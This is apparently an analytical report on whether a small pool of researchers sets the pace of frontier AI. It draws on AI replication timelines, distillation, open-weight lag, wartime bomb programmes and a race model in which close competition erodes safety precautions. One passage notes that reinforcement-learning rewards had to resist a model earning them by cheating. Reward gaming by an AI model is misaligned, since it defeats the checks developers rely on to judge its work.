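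Another index shows a much larger gap. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* gives the October version 45 points, 13 fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. That autumn, the software developer Simon Willison reported a score of 55 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, though possibly on an earlier version of the index. So DeepSeek was behind at least one Chinese rival as well as the American leaders. V4.1 Flash uses only 16 billion parameters at a time, so its score may understate what the team could do with a larger model.

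### What a new team means for the few hundred

DeepSeek's record counts against the replacement reading, because a company with hardly anyone from the American laboratories came close to the frontier in less than two years. Its researchers may since have joined the few hundred, and some are probably among the 200 people in China whom the headhunter York believes can lead large-scale pretraining, but that would mean a company with enough chips and good judgement can add to the pool. The record counts less against the lead reading, since DeepSeek has followed closely without taking first place overall. DeepSeek's effect on the field's pace is harder to judge, because the leading American companies don't disclose how much they use its methods.

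China has many more people such a company could train. The Carnegie Endowment found that 41 per cent of the authors it sampled from NeurIPS 2025 worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. In 2022, the shares were 27 and 46 per cent, though from a much smaller sample. If the 2025 shares hold for all 25,677 authors, about 10,500 work in China, more than 50 times the number in York's estimate. Most would need years of practice before they could lead a large run, and many will never be able to lead one.

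The Carnegie Endowment counts a net outflow of 1,729 researchers from China and a net gain of 2,145 for the United States. But 57 per cent of the researchers in its study took their first degree in China, and 69 per cent of that group now work in China, up from 57 per cent in 2022. DeepSeek can therefore recruit from a growing domestic supply even if many of the best graduates still go abroad.

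## How fast rivals reproduce frontier advances

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1, and several other companies released reasoning models at around the same time. If several groups independently reach the same result within a short time, no one group's members were indispensable to it. But a rival that copied OpenAI might not have been able to make the advance without OpenAI's work. And if a rival works independently but needs ten years, OpenAI's researchers may still have made a large difference to the pace.

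### Multiple discovery

Sociologists made this argument about earlier inventions. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that two or more people made independently at about the same time. It concludes that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Robert Merton called such cases multiples and claimed in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery that only one person makes is the exception that needs explaining.

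Merton still thought exceptional people mattered. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that a genius is equivalent to many less talented scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. If so, losing a genius slows a field down unless many others are working on the same problems.

Lists of discoveries made independently by several people count only successes. Merton conceded that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many people tried and failed. Such lists also define "the same" discovery loosely. Edison, Swan and Lodygin all have a claim to the light bulb, but their lamps weren't identical. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* shows how much the definition matters for patents. In one American sample, examiners cited 14 per cent of patents as grounds for rejecting a later application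 as not new. But often only part of the later application overlapped, and Clancy estimates that inventors reinvented at most 8 per cent of patented inventions over a decade.

Clancy also collected studies of how common multiples are among all the discoveries in a field. In structural biology, separate teams independently worked on the same protein, or a closely related one, in only 2.9 per cent of cases. If an abandoned idea has a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year of being published by someone else, it will more likely than not still be unpublished after 20 years. Ideas that look important in advance attract far more competition, though. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after 20 years falls to 12 per cent. The discoveries most likely to be long delayed if abandoned are therefore those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

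How often companies independently find the same method can indicate how much the pace of AI depends on any one of them. Suppose five companies each have a 40 per cent chance of finding a method within a year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one finds it is 92 per cent, and the chance that two or more do is 66 per cent. With only four companies, the chance that at least one finds it would still be 87 per cent. If each company's chance is instead 5 per cent, two or more find the method only 2 per cent of the time, and losing one company lowers the chance that at least one finds it from 23 to 19 per cent, a much larger proportional loss.

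### Reasoning models after o1

Reasoning was an obviously important problem in 2024, so one would expect several companies to be working on it. Their releases came close together:

| Model | Company | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
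| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

OpenAI revealed the kind of method it used to build o1 but not how to carry it out. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and it published a few complete examples of that reasoning, along with charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and more time spent reasoning. It kept the algorithm, the training problems and the way it scored answers secret, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

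Rivals could learn from this that the approach was worth a lot of compute and roughly what a good result would look like. They still had to find problems of suitable difficulty, rewards that a model couldn't earn by cheating, and an efficient way to generate very long answers. DeepSeek and Moonshot published their solutions within days of each other, so neither could work from the other's paper.

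| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples before reinforcement learning | A few thousand (none for R1-Zero) | A small set |
| Scoring of reasoning problems | Fixed rules and tests | Tests for code; a trained model to check mathematical answers |
| Standard for judging an answer | Average reward of several answers to the same question | Average reward of several answers to the same question |
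| Separate model to predict rewards | No | No |
| Searching a tree of possible steps | Tried, without success | Not used |
| Handling of long answers | Length grew during training | Reused parts of earlier attempts and penalised needless length |

DeepSeek and Moonshot got results similar to o1's without using tree search or grading every step of an answer, the techniques many outsiders had guessed o1 depended on. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek's R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 solved 77.5 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December.

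DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have worked out the details separately, but both already knew that OpenAI had succeeded. They also had some published research in common. DeepSeek had described GRPO, its method of comparing answers, in a paper seven months before o1-preview came out, and Moonshot could read it. DeepSeek's early work makes it likely that somebody would have built a reasoning model without OpenAI's example, but it doesn't show whether that would have taken another six months or three years.

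Release dates are also an imperfect measure of how long the work took. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, although Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model until five months after the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it. The table may therefore understate both how quickly Anthropic reproduced the method and how far the field as a whole was behind OpenAI.

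R1 would be much weaker evidence of DeepSeek's ability if it had learned mainly from American models. In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning abilities from American models to train R1 and V3. In material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek had denied that R1 learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. R1-Zero partly supports the denial because it had no worked examples to copy, but it started from V3, whose training text may have included other models' answers.

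### AlphaFold 2 and GPT-4

Academics took about seven months to come close to AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure system that DeepMind presented in late 2020. They knew the broad outline of its design, including its use of attention, but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published its full method on the same day as the paper on their own system, RoseTTAFold, so they had to work out the details themselves. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half as much compute.

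The RoseTTAFold team was small but had exceptional expertise. Its leader, David Baker, later shared the Nobel Prize with DeepMind's John Jumper and Demis Hassabis. The case shows that researchers outside DeepMind could make most of the advance, but not that a group without such expertise could have done so.

Google and Anthropic took about a year to match GPT-4, nearly three times as long as DeepSeek took to follow o1 with R1. Part of the difference is probably that matching GPT-4 required pretraining a very large new model, whereas a company could build a reasoning model on a base model it already had. A long delay may therefore reflect a wait for chips rather than a lack of the right people.

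### How knowledge reaches a rival

The same delay can mean different things for the scarcity claim, depending on how the rival obtained the knowledge:

| Channel | What the rival gets | Bearing on the scarcity claim |
|---|---|---|
| Independent invention | Nothing from the first team | Counts fully against it, if the second team is soon enough |
| Knowing that something works | A direction worth pursuing | Counts against the replacement reading, but hardly against the pace reading |
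| Publications | A method, often without the practical details | Shows that others can use an idea, not that they would have had it |
| People who change jobs | Methods and experience | May support it, if the rival could not have succeeded without them |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers | Says little about whether the rival could have built the stronger model |

Just knowing that something works can save a lot of time. Suppose a company has ten promising ideas, each needing six months of work, and enough chips to pursue two at a time. If one of the ten is right, the company will take 18 months on average to find it. Once a rival reveals which idea works, the same researchers need only six months. A company that copies an advance quickly might therefore have taken much longer to discover it independently.

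Job moves are harder to interpret. According to 华尔街见闻, Zhou Chang, who had led multimodal pretraining at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in 2024 and quickly helped it make a breakthrough that underlies its video model, Seedance. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Z.ai's GLM-4.5, moved to Moonshot in 2026 and worked mainly on post-training for coding agents, one of Z.ai's strengths. ByteDance's and Moonshot's progress supports the claim that such researchers are scarce if the companies needed these hires to catch up, but much less if the hires only saved a few months.

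The same article reports that technical details leak most often through job interviews, where candidates reveal their teams' methods. A detail that someone can explain in an interview isn't tacit knowledge, and a rival can use it without hiring the candidate.

### Whether copying can make up for a tenfold compute gap

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether companies could compete with the leaders on a tenth of the compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A smaller company can invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods or train on the output of their models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller company more than it helps the leaders.

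Epoch AI doubts that companies short of chips have an advantage in inventing new methods. A shortage may push a company towards riskier and more efficient methods, as it perhaps did at DeepSeek, but the leading companies can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Companies with plenty of compute developed both large transformer language models and reasoning models.

Reproducing the leaders' methods helps, but probably not enough to offset a tenfold gap. Even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed their need to do research. The leaders can also copy their smaller rivals, especially when those rivals publish their work.

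Distillation most clearly favours the smaller company, because the leader has already paid for the stronger model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, which is less than 0.03 per cent of the text on which Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6 per cent of AIME problems, not far below R1's score, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 28.9 per cent. MiniMax allegedly collected about 25 times as much text from Claude as DeepSeek used for these models.

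Epoch AI guesses from this and other patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute a company needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, across a broad range of abilities. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in general use, and a company still needs its own reinforcement learning to build a good reasoning model. Epoch AI concludes that all three approaches together probably can't make up for a tenfold gap, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models might.

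Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation and credits its own changes to the model's architecture. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro supports Moonshot's account, because it improved on K3 after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. The timing is some evidence for this, but Moonshot could have used data it had collected earlier, and nobody outside the companies knows how well the defences worked.

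### How far behind open-weight models are

Most leading open-weight models come from companies with less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, so their lag gives a rough measure of all these channels combined. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, even though Amazon can afford far more chips than Moonshot.

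The lag in cybersecurity looks longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model in that field, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Timing may explain much of the difference. In Raschka's calculation, a model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out in July, so its lag had grown to roughly six months by 16 October, the date of Barry's estimate, assuming no other open-weight model had overtaken it. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November cut the general lag to 64 days.

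The new model probably reduced the lag in cybersecurity by less. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) before releasing the weights. An open-weight model can therefore trail in cybersecurity because its developer chose to hold it back, and a lag with that cause isn't evidence of how skilled the developer's researchers are.

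Other estimates also depend on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* puts the general lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a range of 6 to 18 months. These comparisons leave out models the leading companies have built but not released, so rivals may be further behind the true frontier.

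On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. This lag can be used to estimate roughly how much smaller companies make up for having fewer chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become two to ten times as efficient each year, effective compute at the frontier grows 10- to 50-fold a year. A company with a tenth of the leaders' training compute and equally good methods would then be 7 to 12 months behind. To be only four months behind, it would have to get about three to five times as much out of its compute as the leaders do. Epoch AI estimates that distillation could provide an advantage that large, but better researchers could too. The company would need a smaller advantage if the gap in training compute were less than tenfold.

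## Small elites in the Manhattan Project and other state programmes

AI companies can reproduce a rival's advance within months partly because they can hire its staff, read published research and rent chips. The governments that tried to build atomic bombs in the 1940s had far less of this help, so their programmes show more clearly what a few experts could achieve alone. The American programme, the Manhattan Project, was mostly heavy industry. People also compare AI companies with Los Alamos, the project's secret laboratory in New Mexico, where a group of famous physicists designed the first atomic bombs, but the laboratory was a small part of the project.

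### People and money

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes its figures from a once-secret official report. The project grew from hardly any staff in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 in June 1944. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on it before the war ended, assuming that it had to replace 17 per cent of its workers every month. By the end of 1946 it had made about 610,000 hires, though some people may have been hired twice.

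Most of these people built or ran factories. A bomb needs either uranium-235, which is hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which comes from reactors. Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated the uranium, and Hanford in Washington state made the plutonium. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending up to the end of 1945:

| Part of the project | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
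| Oak Ridge | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

The US government spent about half a billion dollars on each of two Oak Ridge plants that separated uranium by different methods. It built both partly because nobody could be sure in advance which would work. An AI company with plenty of chips can similarly try several approaches when it can't predict which will work.

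Los Alamos had at most a couple of thousand civilian employees, according to Wellerstein. About 1,800 technically trained soldiers also worked there by August 1945, but even with them the laboratory's staff equalled only about 3 per cent of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

The number of senior scientists was much smaller still. *Manhattan District History*, the official account by Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), gives no total but names the people who took part in the main decisions. Nine theorists met in Berkeley in June 1942 to review what physicists knew about the bomb. The board that advised on technical questions at Los Alamos from July 1944 had 16 members. About 20 scientists, some very senior, came from Britain. So a few dozen people probably made most of the important design decisions.

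Hawkins and colleagues report that the laboratory could recruit senior scientists fairly easily, because it needed few, already knew most of them and could usually get them released from other work. It had more trouble finding junior scientists and skilled technicians, because its workforce doubled about every nine months. The ease of recruiting senior scientists doesn't show that they were replaceable, since a laboratory with the highest wartime priority could recruit almost anyone it wanted. Construction workers at Hanford were replaceable, since the project finished the plant even though about 20 per cent of them left each month.

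### The switch to implosion

Los Alamos first planned to use the same simple bomb design for uranium and plutonium. A gun would fire one piece of the material into another, and together they would exceed the critical mass, the amount needed for a runaway chain reaction. The laboratory received its first reactor-made plutonium from Oak Ridge in April 1944 (Morgan, 2021, *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels*). Emilio Segrè's group found that it contained plutonium-240, whose atoms split spontaneously so often that the chain reaction would start before the two pieces came together.

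On 17 July 1944, Los Alamos gave up on the plutonium gun, according to the US Department of Energy's online history of the project. The remaining option was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once until it becomes dense enough to explode. Few people at the laboratory had taken it seriously before 1944. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, created two new divisions to work on implosion. They tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test, 364 days after the laboratory gave up on the gun.

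A handful of people made that possible, and the record gives some idea of who could have taken their places.

| Person | Contribution | Who else might have done it |
|---|---|---|
| Seth Neddermeyer | Began the implosion experiments | Richard Tolman had proposed implosion in 1942 |
| John von Neumann | Proposed a faster implosion with more explosive | Edward Teller also saw that it would compress the metal |
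| James Tuck | Helped to devise lenses of explosive that focus the blast inwards | Elizabeth Boggs had independently built a similar lens in Pennsylvania |
| George Kistiakowsky | Took over the explosives work from Neddermeyer | No obvious equal among American civilians |
| Rudolf Peierls | Led the calculations after Teller moved to other work | Nobody available, according to his superior |
| Robert Christy | Proposed a solid plutonium core instead of a hollow one | Von Neumann and Teller had related but more complicated designs |

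The ideas had several possible sources, as research on multiple discovery would predict. *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (Brown and Borovina, 2021) reports that Boggs's lens already achieved some focusing before she joined the war work at Los Alamos. People who could turn the ideas into a working bomb were harder to find. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, wrote in a 1949 letter that the laboratory could not have put another senior physicist in Peierls's job "without crippling some other phases of the work". *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?* (Chadwick and Chadwick, 2021) quotes this letter and one from the laboratory's next director, who said that the United States largely lacked specialists in hydrodynamics, the physics of flowing materials. Both men were writing to document Britain's contribution, so they may have overstated it. But Hawkins and colleagues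 also say that the laboratory's nuclear physicists had little experience in this field.

Los Alamos had many brilliant physicists but lacked a particular skill, which it obtained from an ally. It also replaced two leaders of the implosion work within months, when Peierls took over from Teller and Kistiakowsky from Neddermeyer. These changes suggest that not every prominent person was indispensable, although both replacements came from very small pools of qualified people.

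Even the credit for the solid core is disputed. The first draft of the patent names only Christy, the final version names Christy and Peierls, and Lorna Arnold credits Peierls in a later history. Chadwick and Chadwick conclude from the archives that the idea was Christy's. Historians disagree about this one invention despite having access to patents, progress reports and interviews, so outsiders are unlikely to be able to divide the credit for an AI model from a list of contributors.

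### How much the implosion team changed the timetable

The specialists probably did not affect when the United States had its first usable bomb. In August 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, promised a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year. The air force dropped the first on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. If implosion had failed, Hanford's plutonium would have been useless for the war. The first bomb would still have been ready at about the same time, but the second might have taken months longer.

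A faster design team could not have done much to bring the plutonium bomb forward either, because its date depended on two things:

date of the first plutonium bomb = the later of (a working design, enough plutonium)

Hanford delivered its first plutonium to Los Alamos in February 1945, but according to *The Taming of Plutonium* (2021), there was not enough for an implosion bomb until the middle of the year. The laboratory had set its deadline to match. The design and the plutonium were ready at nearly the same time, so a delay to either would have postponed the test, but speeding up only one would have gained little. AI research would be similar if the elasticity of substitution between its inputs were zero.

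Von Neumann realised that a stronger implosion would need less of the scarce plutonium, so bombs could be ready sooner. A more efficient training method similarly reduces the compute needed to train an AI model. Christy's solid core used plutonium less efficiently, but was chosen because it was more likely to work.

When Los Alamos settled on its final design in April 1945, a group at the California Institute of Technology took on a standby implosion programme in case of failure. Similarly, ByteDance reportedly keeps two teams in its core areas.

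### What spying saved the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had capable physicists but very little uranium. *An Early History of Heavy Water* reports that in 1940 Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, sent young colleagues to buy uranium nitrate in photography shops. By March 1943 he was receiving reports from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist. Fuchs later joined the British group at Los Alamos and passed on the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945.

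The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that Fuchs and other spies saved Soviet scientists about two years, but doesn't explain how those estimates were made. An interviewee in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* argues that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb anyway, but that spying let it avoid the Americans' dead ends and use a fraction of the time and labour. The claim about labour is doubtful. Wellerstein has seen estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, more than his own figure for the American one, though the two totals may not count the same kinds of workers.

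The claim about time is also doubtful. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Stalin greatly expanded the project. The United States, with no design to copy, took only about three years from the founding of the Manhattan Project in August 1942 to the Trinity test. The war had devastated much of Soviet industry, so the Soviet project might have taken considerably longer without spying. But even with a stolen design, the Soviets had to produce their own plutonium, and their first reactor for doing so did not start until 1948.

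A state could know how to enrich uranium and still struggle for years to build a plant that worked. *Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008) describes a Soviet report from August 1945 that listed the main American methods for making bomb material. Three years later, the Soviet Union completed a plant meant to produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. In 1949 its uranium was only 40 per cent enriched, according to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, which also covers earlier countries' attempts. A group of physicists worked around the clock for a month to purify some of it and produced 400 grams, less than half a day's planned output. This failure did not delay the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium.

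A physicist wrote in *Condensates in Quantum Chromodynamics*, a paper for the centenary of Kurchatov's birth, that the Soviet project might not have succeeded so quickly without him. A tribute is weak evidence, but this one praises Kurchatov above all as an organiser, and a programme of 600,000 people probably needed good organisation at least as much as original physics.

### Why eminent physicists were not enough in Germany

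Germany started organised work on uranium in April 1939 and had Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, but it never came close to a bomb. *Piles of piles* (2020), which compares wartime reactor projects, attributes this failure to organisation as well as science. Germany began the war with two rival programmes, and in December 1941 the army sharply reduced its funding because it saw no certain use in the near future. In 1942, the government gave up on a bomb and left Heisenberg with a small reactor project.

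Peierls thought that the German physicists had also made a scientific mistake. In an article quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), he wrote that they never carefully estimated the critical size and so tended to overestimate the size of bomb needed. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), which first appeared on the website of the Heisenberg Society, agrees that Heisenberg did not calculate a precise figure but says this was deliberate. The society has an obvious interest in the explanation that is kinder to him. Neither account shows that a better calculation would have given Germany a bomb. The German scientists told the government that building one in time was unrealistic, and they were right. Even the United States, which had far more industry and was not being bombed, finished its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

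In Britain, by contrast, Peierls and Otto Frisch did make the missing calculation. In March 1940 they estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 and concluded that a bomb was feasible. Their short memorandum led to a British government study, which helped speed up the American work. Two people with good judgement may therefore have influenced when a project of half a million people began. Germany had lost some of this talent by dismissing scientists, including Bethe.

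### Rocket specialists who changed sides

German rocket engineers are a rare case of experts moving from one state programme to another. After the war, Wernher von Braun, who had led development of the V-2 missile, and more than 100 colleagues went to work for the US Army. The Soviet Union took over much of the V-2's production site and in October 1946 moved a separate group of German specialists, led by Helmut Gröttrup, to Russia, many against their will.

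Both countries were soon launching V-2s, so they had evidently learned a good deal of practical knowledge from the German engineers and the captured parts and documents. The Soviet Union then kept the Germans away from its most important new work and sent them home by the end of 1953. In 1957, a rocket from Sergei Korolev's design bureau put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Korolev had worked on rockets since the 1930s, which suggests that foreign experts help most when local engineers can learn from them and then continue alone.

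Von Braun's group had stayed together, which the studies of analysts and inventors found to be an advantage, but the American government had chosen a rival Navy project to launch its first satellite. After Sputnik, the government turned to von Braun as well, and his team put a satellite in orbit in January 1958, less than three months after getting approval. The United States had the more famous group but reached orbit second, largely because of a management decision. Google's late release of a chatbot is a similar case.

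### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like the Manhattan Project, frontier AI combines a few influential designers with very expensive facilities. It also faces a similar problem with secrecy. Los Alamos held a weekly colloquium where anyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training could learn about most of the laboratory's work. This openness made it easier for scientists to help or replace one another, but it also meant that a single spy could learn a great deal, a risk AI companies also face.

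The comparison is much weaker for pay and competition. No other American employer could offer physicists the chance to build an atomic bomb, and the government virtually froze Los Alamos salaries above $400 a month. Technicians there often earned more than young scientists. When the army drafted scientists under 22, the laboratory got them back as soldiers. Some of the world's most important scientists earned fairly ordinary salaries, while AI researchers can earn tens of millions of dollars a year because several rich companies want to hire them. The difference in pay reflects the number of employers competing for each group more than the group's importance.

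Los Alamos also had a fixed goal, and its main task was over once a bomb exploded. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* explains that the theory of the bomb was already known in outline in early 1943. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting which method will work on a larger model, and after each success they have to choose what to try next. Good judgement may therefore matter more often in AI than it did at Los Alamos.

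Hardly anyone except spies moved between the wartime programmes, and a country that obtained the design still had to build its own reactors and factories. AI researchers often change companies, and their new employers usually have chips already. A leaked method can therefore help a rival within months, so the four years the Soviet Union needed to catch up are a poor guide to how long an AI company could keep its lead.

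## What the answer means for the race between developers

AI developers are in a race if each gains so much from being first that it takes less care than it would without rivals. For example, a company might test a model for two weeks instead of two months because a competitor is about to release one. If only a few hundred people can build frontier models, that affects who leads the race, how long a lead lasts and whether anyone inside the companies can slow the race down.

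### Why close races are less safe

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

score = c − s

The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity and ranges from 0 (the team doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

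Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To beat a leader with safety level s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower gains nothing by taking the extra risk as long as s is no higher than Δ / e, so the leader chooses

s = Δ / e

or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 per cent chance.

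If a company could release its model six months earlier by dropping all precautions, one unit of score would equal a six-month lead. At an enmity of 1, a three-month lead would allow a safety level of 0.5, and a one-month lead only 0.17. Rivals often reproduce frontier advances within months, so leads this short are realistic.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

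| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut its precautions. But in some cases, for example when enmity and µ are both low, a race in which all capabilities are public can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own.

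Armstrong and colleagues also found that a higher µ always reduces the danger, because skill then counts for more than skipping precautions. A scarcity of crucial skills could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how often the few people who have them change jobs. If they stay where they are, companies will differ widely in capability and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. If they move often, the gaps will narrow and the leader will have less room for caution.

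The model is too simple to predict the real chance of a disaster. It has one race with one winner, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have overtaken one another several times. Its teams also can't hire each other's staff, copy each other's methods or agree to slow down together.

### When hiring changes the speed of the frontier

A second example adds hiring. Suppose two companies have research inputs of 100 and 60, and each makes progress in proportion to its input. If researchers who supply ten units of input move from the leader to the follower, the inputs become 90 and 70. If ten units move the other way instead, the inputs become 110 and 50. The example assumes that researchers are equally productive at both companies and have enough compute at either one, and that nobody replaces those who leave.

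The effect on the frontier depends on how much the leader can use of the follower's work:

speed of the frontier = leader's input + k × follower's input

k is 0 if the companies keep everything secret and 1 if they share everything and never duplicate each other's work. The table shows how the speed of the frontier changes and includes a case in which the ten units leave the leader and stop doing AI research.

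| Assumption | Ten units to the follower | Ten units to the leader | Ten units leave the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared (k = 0) | −10% | +10% | −10% |
| Half shared (k = 0.5) | −3.8% | +3.8% | −7.7% |
| Everything shared (k = 1) | 0% | 0% | −6.3% |
| Everything shared, with diminishing returns | +0.6% | −1.1% | −2.9% |

The last row replaces each company's input with its square root, as might happen if researchers at the larger company have to wait for the same chips. A move to the follower then speeds up the field, because the researchers were adding less at the larger company. If they also lose a fifth of their productivity by moving, as the Wall Street analysts did, the field slows by 1.3 per cent in the third row, whichever direction they move. Leaving the field is the only move that slows the frontier in every row.

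Hiring affects the lead more than it affects the frontier. If the leader has 100 units of input, the follower has 60, and they share nothing, the lead grows by 40 units a year. If ten units of input move from the leader to the follower, the lead grows by only 20 a year. The follower would have to hire more than 20 units from the leader to start closing the gap.

Researchers who take secrets with them when they move can reduce the lead at once. Suppose they move after a year, when the lead is 40, and bring secrets worth half of it. The lead drops to 20 and is back at 40 a year later. By then it would have been 60 if they had brought only their skill, and 80 if they had stayed.

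### If a few hundred people really are that scarce

If the scarcity claim is true, a company has good reason to hide its methods even from its own staff, and to pay departing researchers to wait before joining a rival. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Such measures protect the lead, which in the race model allows the leader to be more careful. They also keep rivals from learning how close they are to the leader. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which companies need to agree on a slower pace.

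The model also implies that a race is safer when the leader hires the follower's best people. That conclusion depends on the leader using its larger lead to take precautions. A real company might use the lead to move faster instead, and if its judgement proved poor, competitors could not easily overtake it.

Scarce researchers would also have power over their employers. A company that can't replace someone for a year or two has to take that person's pay demands and views on safety seriously. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their top researchers. But the researchers may want other things, including more chips and faster releases.

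Governments would have reason to treat individual researchers as strategic assets. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) describes the race as increasingly a contest over researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Such travel limits make it harder for other countries to recruit or question researchers, but they also cut those researchers off from foreign colleagues and may discourage talented people from working in the field.

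More than half of the researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's study earned their first degree in China. Refusing them American visas would leave much of the scarce talent to the United States' main rival, while admitting them freely would carry some risk of spying. Watching a few hundred famous researchers would not remove that risk, because less prominent employees can also steal secrets. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems.

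### If compute sets the pace

If the pace of frontier AI progress does not depend on a few hundred scarce researchers, hiring campaigns mostly change who gets paid and which company gets the credit. A researcher who resigns in protest slows development very little, because a colleague takes over the work.

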